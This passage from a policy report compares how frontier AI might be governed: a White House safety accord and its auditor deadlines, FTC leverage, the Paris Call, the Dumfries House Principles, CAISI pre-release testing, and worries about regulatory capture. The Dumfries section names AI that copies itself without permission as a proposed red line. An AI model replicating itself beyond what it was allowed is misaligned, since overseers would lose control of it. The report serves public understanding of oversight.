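Each company also runs its own controls, which may explain why Zuckerberg could sign. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and prefers that each company take responsibility for its own products. The accord commits the companies to meet regularly and develop common standards, but does not require them to accept one another's judgement.

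Consumer protection law might still give the accord some force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public promises, for example about privacy, as deception. If Halden signed the accord, told customers that an outside auditor checked its controls and never hired one, the FTC would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker if Halden hired an auditor who did a poor job, because the accord does not define a good audit. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order to stop, with fines only if the company breaks it.

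Nobody has tested this theory on the accord. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, knows what the companies have promised because he is a vice-chair of the administration's AI task force, but he works for a president who wants them to police themselves. State attorneys general can use similar laws without the president's approval. California's suit against OpenAI over its public assurances about safety may show how far those laws reach.

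The accord originally had no deadlines, but the task force and the six companies set some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines from a White House statement.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
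| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" bring independent directors together to check whether the company has kept to the accord |

The last commitment is weaker than the others because, under the wording quoted by CNA, a company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would still have met it.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check, since by February anyone can ask each company for the name of its auditor. But there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the December commitments don't include publishing what they find. Illinois's law requires a published summary, so the public may learn more from a state audit in 2028 than from the federal pledge.

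Companies also have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would check. An auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be auditing its own work. Since the standards are internal, each of the six companies could adopt a different minimum. The planned standards authority could supply a common minimum and qualified auditors, though probably not by those deadlines.

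### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two European initiatives are broader in membership or subject but no more binding. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026 with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that month that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They did not set deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

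The Dumfries House Principles came out of meetings that King Charles III hosted for AI companies in September and December. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that published them, said they grew out of confidential discussions among companies, government and academics, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The principles give developers and deployers a share of responsibility when harm was foreseeable, as quoted by The National. They also call for international agreement on red lines such as biological weapons and AI that copies itself without permission. The companies helped to draft the ten principles but have not formally signed them, and the text does not require progress reports, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026).

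Such statements can still lead to firmer commitments. Companies published safety frameworks after making an unenforceable pledge in Seoul, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global AI agreement at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. But unlike the Dumfries House Principles, the Seoul pledge specified a document and a date.

### What government testers add

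The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has examined OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to similar access in May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers do give the government access, but the number of evaluations doesn't show how often a result changed a developer's plans.

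Government testers can use information that no industry body has. OpenAI's blueprint, quoted by Khan, lists classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, secure computers and the ability to work with allied governments. Suppose intelligence officers know which step in making a nerve agent has defeated a terrorist group. A government tester could check whether Petrel solves that step. Halden couldn't write the test because it doesn't know about the group, and the Forum couldn't publish it because the group could then learn what to ask.

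Khan warns that the government can't yet do this smoothly. The people who test models need security clearances, and agencies need a way to share secrets with them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting rules for disclosure before the first classified result. The public would get a general rating, the developer would get more detail in confidence, and only the specifics of a dangerous ability would be classified. Without such rules, they fear, officials would classify more and more, and the public would learn little from the tests.

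A government also has authority over companies that never volunteered. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary arrangement for reviewing top models before release. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure, according to Axios. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. No industry body could have imposed similar restrictions on a developer that refused to cooperate.

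The episode supports the case for clearer rules as much as for government power. Companies have trouble preparing for government tests when they don't know what will be tested or what counts as a pass. Political disputes can also interfere. Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in two lawsuits when CAISI expanded its agreements, and Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice to run the centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director left after about three months. Amodei's proposal limits the government's power to four named risks and calls for protection against favouritism, which seems wise given these events.

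CAISI has no permanent legal basis, and ETV Bharat reports doubts within the industry about its expertise and funding. Under OpenAI's blueprint, those weaknesses could make its tests ineffective. If developers had ten models to release in a year and the centre could fully evaluate only four, the deadline would allow the other six to be released with incomplete tests.

American authority has limits too. A rule on who may sell in the United States would apply to foreign companies that want American customers, and Kahn thinks other countries might come to rely on the results, as many do with American drug approvals. But the rule would not cover a model that another government built for its own army, and it could not recall an open-weight model published abroad. Other countries can add their own rules. According to Piper Alderman, Australia's planned regulator would have power over any frontier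 developer operating there.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who can penalise | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, consulting developers at first | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first, later a bar on sales in the US | Developers of less capable models |
| Amodei's federal regulation | Congress, with government and industry setting standards for evaluators | An agency or authorised private testers | The government | Smaller developers and models |
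| Altman's international forum | Governments, experts and others, led by the US | The forum | Members that withhold technology | Countries and companies that do not join |
| Planned standards authority | A body founded by three developers | Qualified auditors, perhaps the authority too | Undecided | Meta and many open-source developers at first |
| White House accord | Each company, with common standards to follow | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee | Nobody under the accord | Amazon, Microsoft and everyone else who did not sign |
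| CAISI agreements | CAISI, working with developers | CAISI | Nobody under the agreements | Developers without an agreement |

Only the last row describes testing with a track record of several years. The other rows describe intentions, which have already changed, since the planned authority would not have the federal oversight that Hassabis wanted.

### Capture, exclusion and speed

Aidan Gomez of Cohere has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with these developers, so he has an interest too, but the objection would be reasonable from anyone. A body founded by three developers would decide which of their competitors' models count as frontier models and what those competitors must do.

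Testing costs create a related problem. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers do not. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most small companies. But Khan compares the requirements to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches on entering the frontier tier, just as it begins to threaten the leaders. Public funding for a small developer's first evaluation would remove much of this barrier without exempting dangerous models.

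Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is harder to prevent. Nguyen and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose that only money from outside the industry fund the definition of "safe", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment and institutions with a record of public service run the tests. This seems more promising than relying on a well-chosen board, though somebody would still have to find the outside money. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) likewise recommends accepting the companies' help only if governments and civil society take part in setting the standards.

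Supporters of an industry-funded body stress speed and expertise. Hassabis suggests updating the tests every three months initially, which no legislature could do. Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and an industry-funded body could pay enough to hire some. David Sacks, who ran AI policy for the Trump administration and has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred Hassabis's idea to direct government regulation.

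The argument from expertise is weaker than the argument from speed. Khan notes that the government could hire testers and obtain access to models itself, and that with only about five leading developers, public testing might be quicker than building a private industry of assessors. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, shows that companies will lend good people to an organisation they take seriously, but it also had the backing of a federal regulator.

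Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety research organisation, understood the practical reasons for starting with voluntary tests, as Hassabis proposed, but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules. Hassabis's condition for moving to mandatory rules is that the tests first prove effective, but it does not specify who would judge this or by when. If Petrel did badly in the voluntary round, Halden would have an incentive to argue that the tests were not ready yet.
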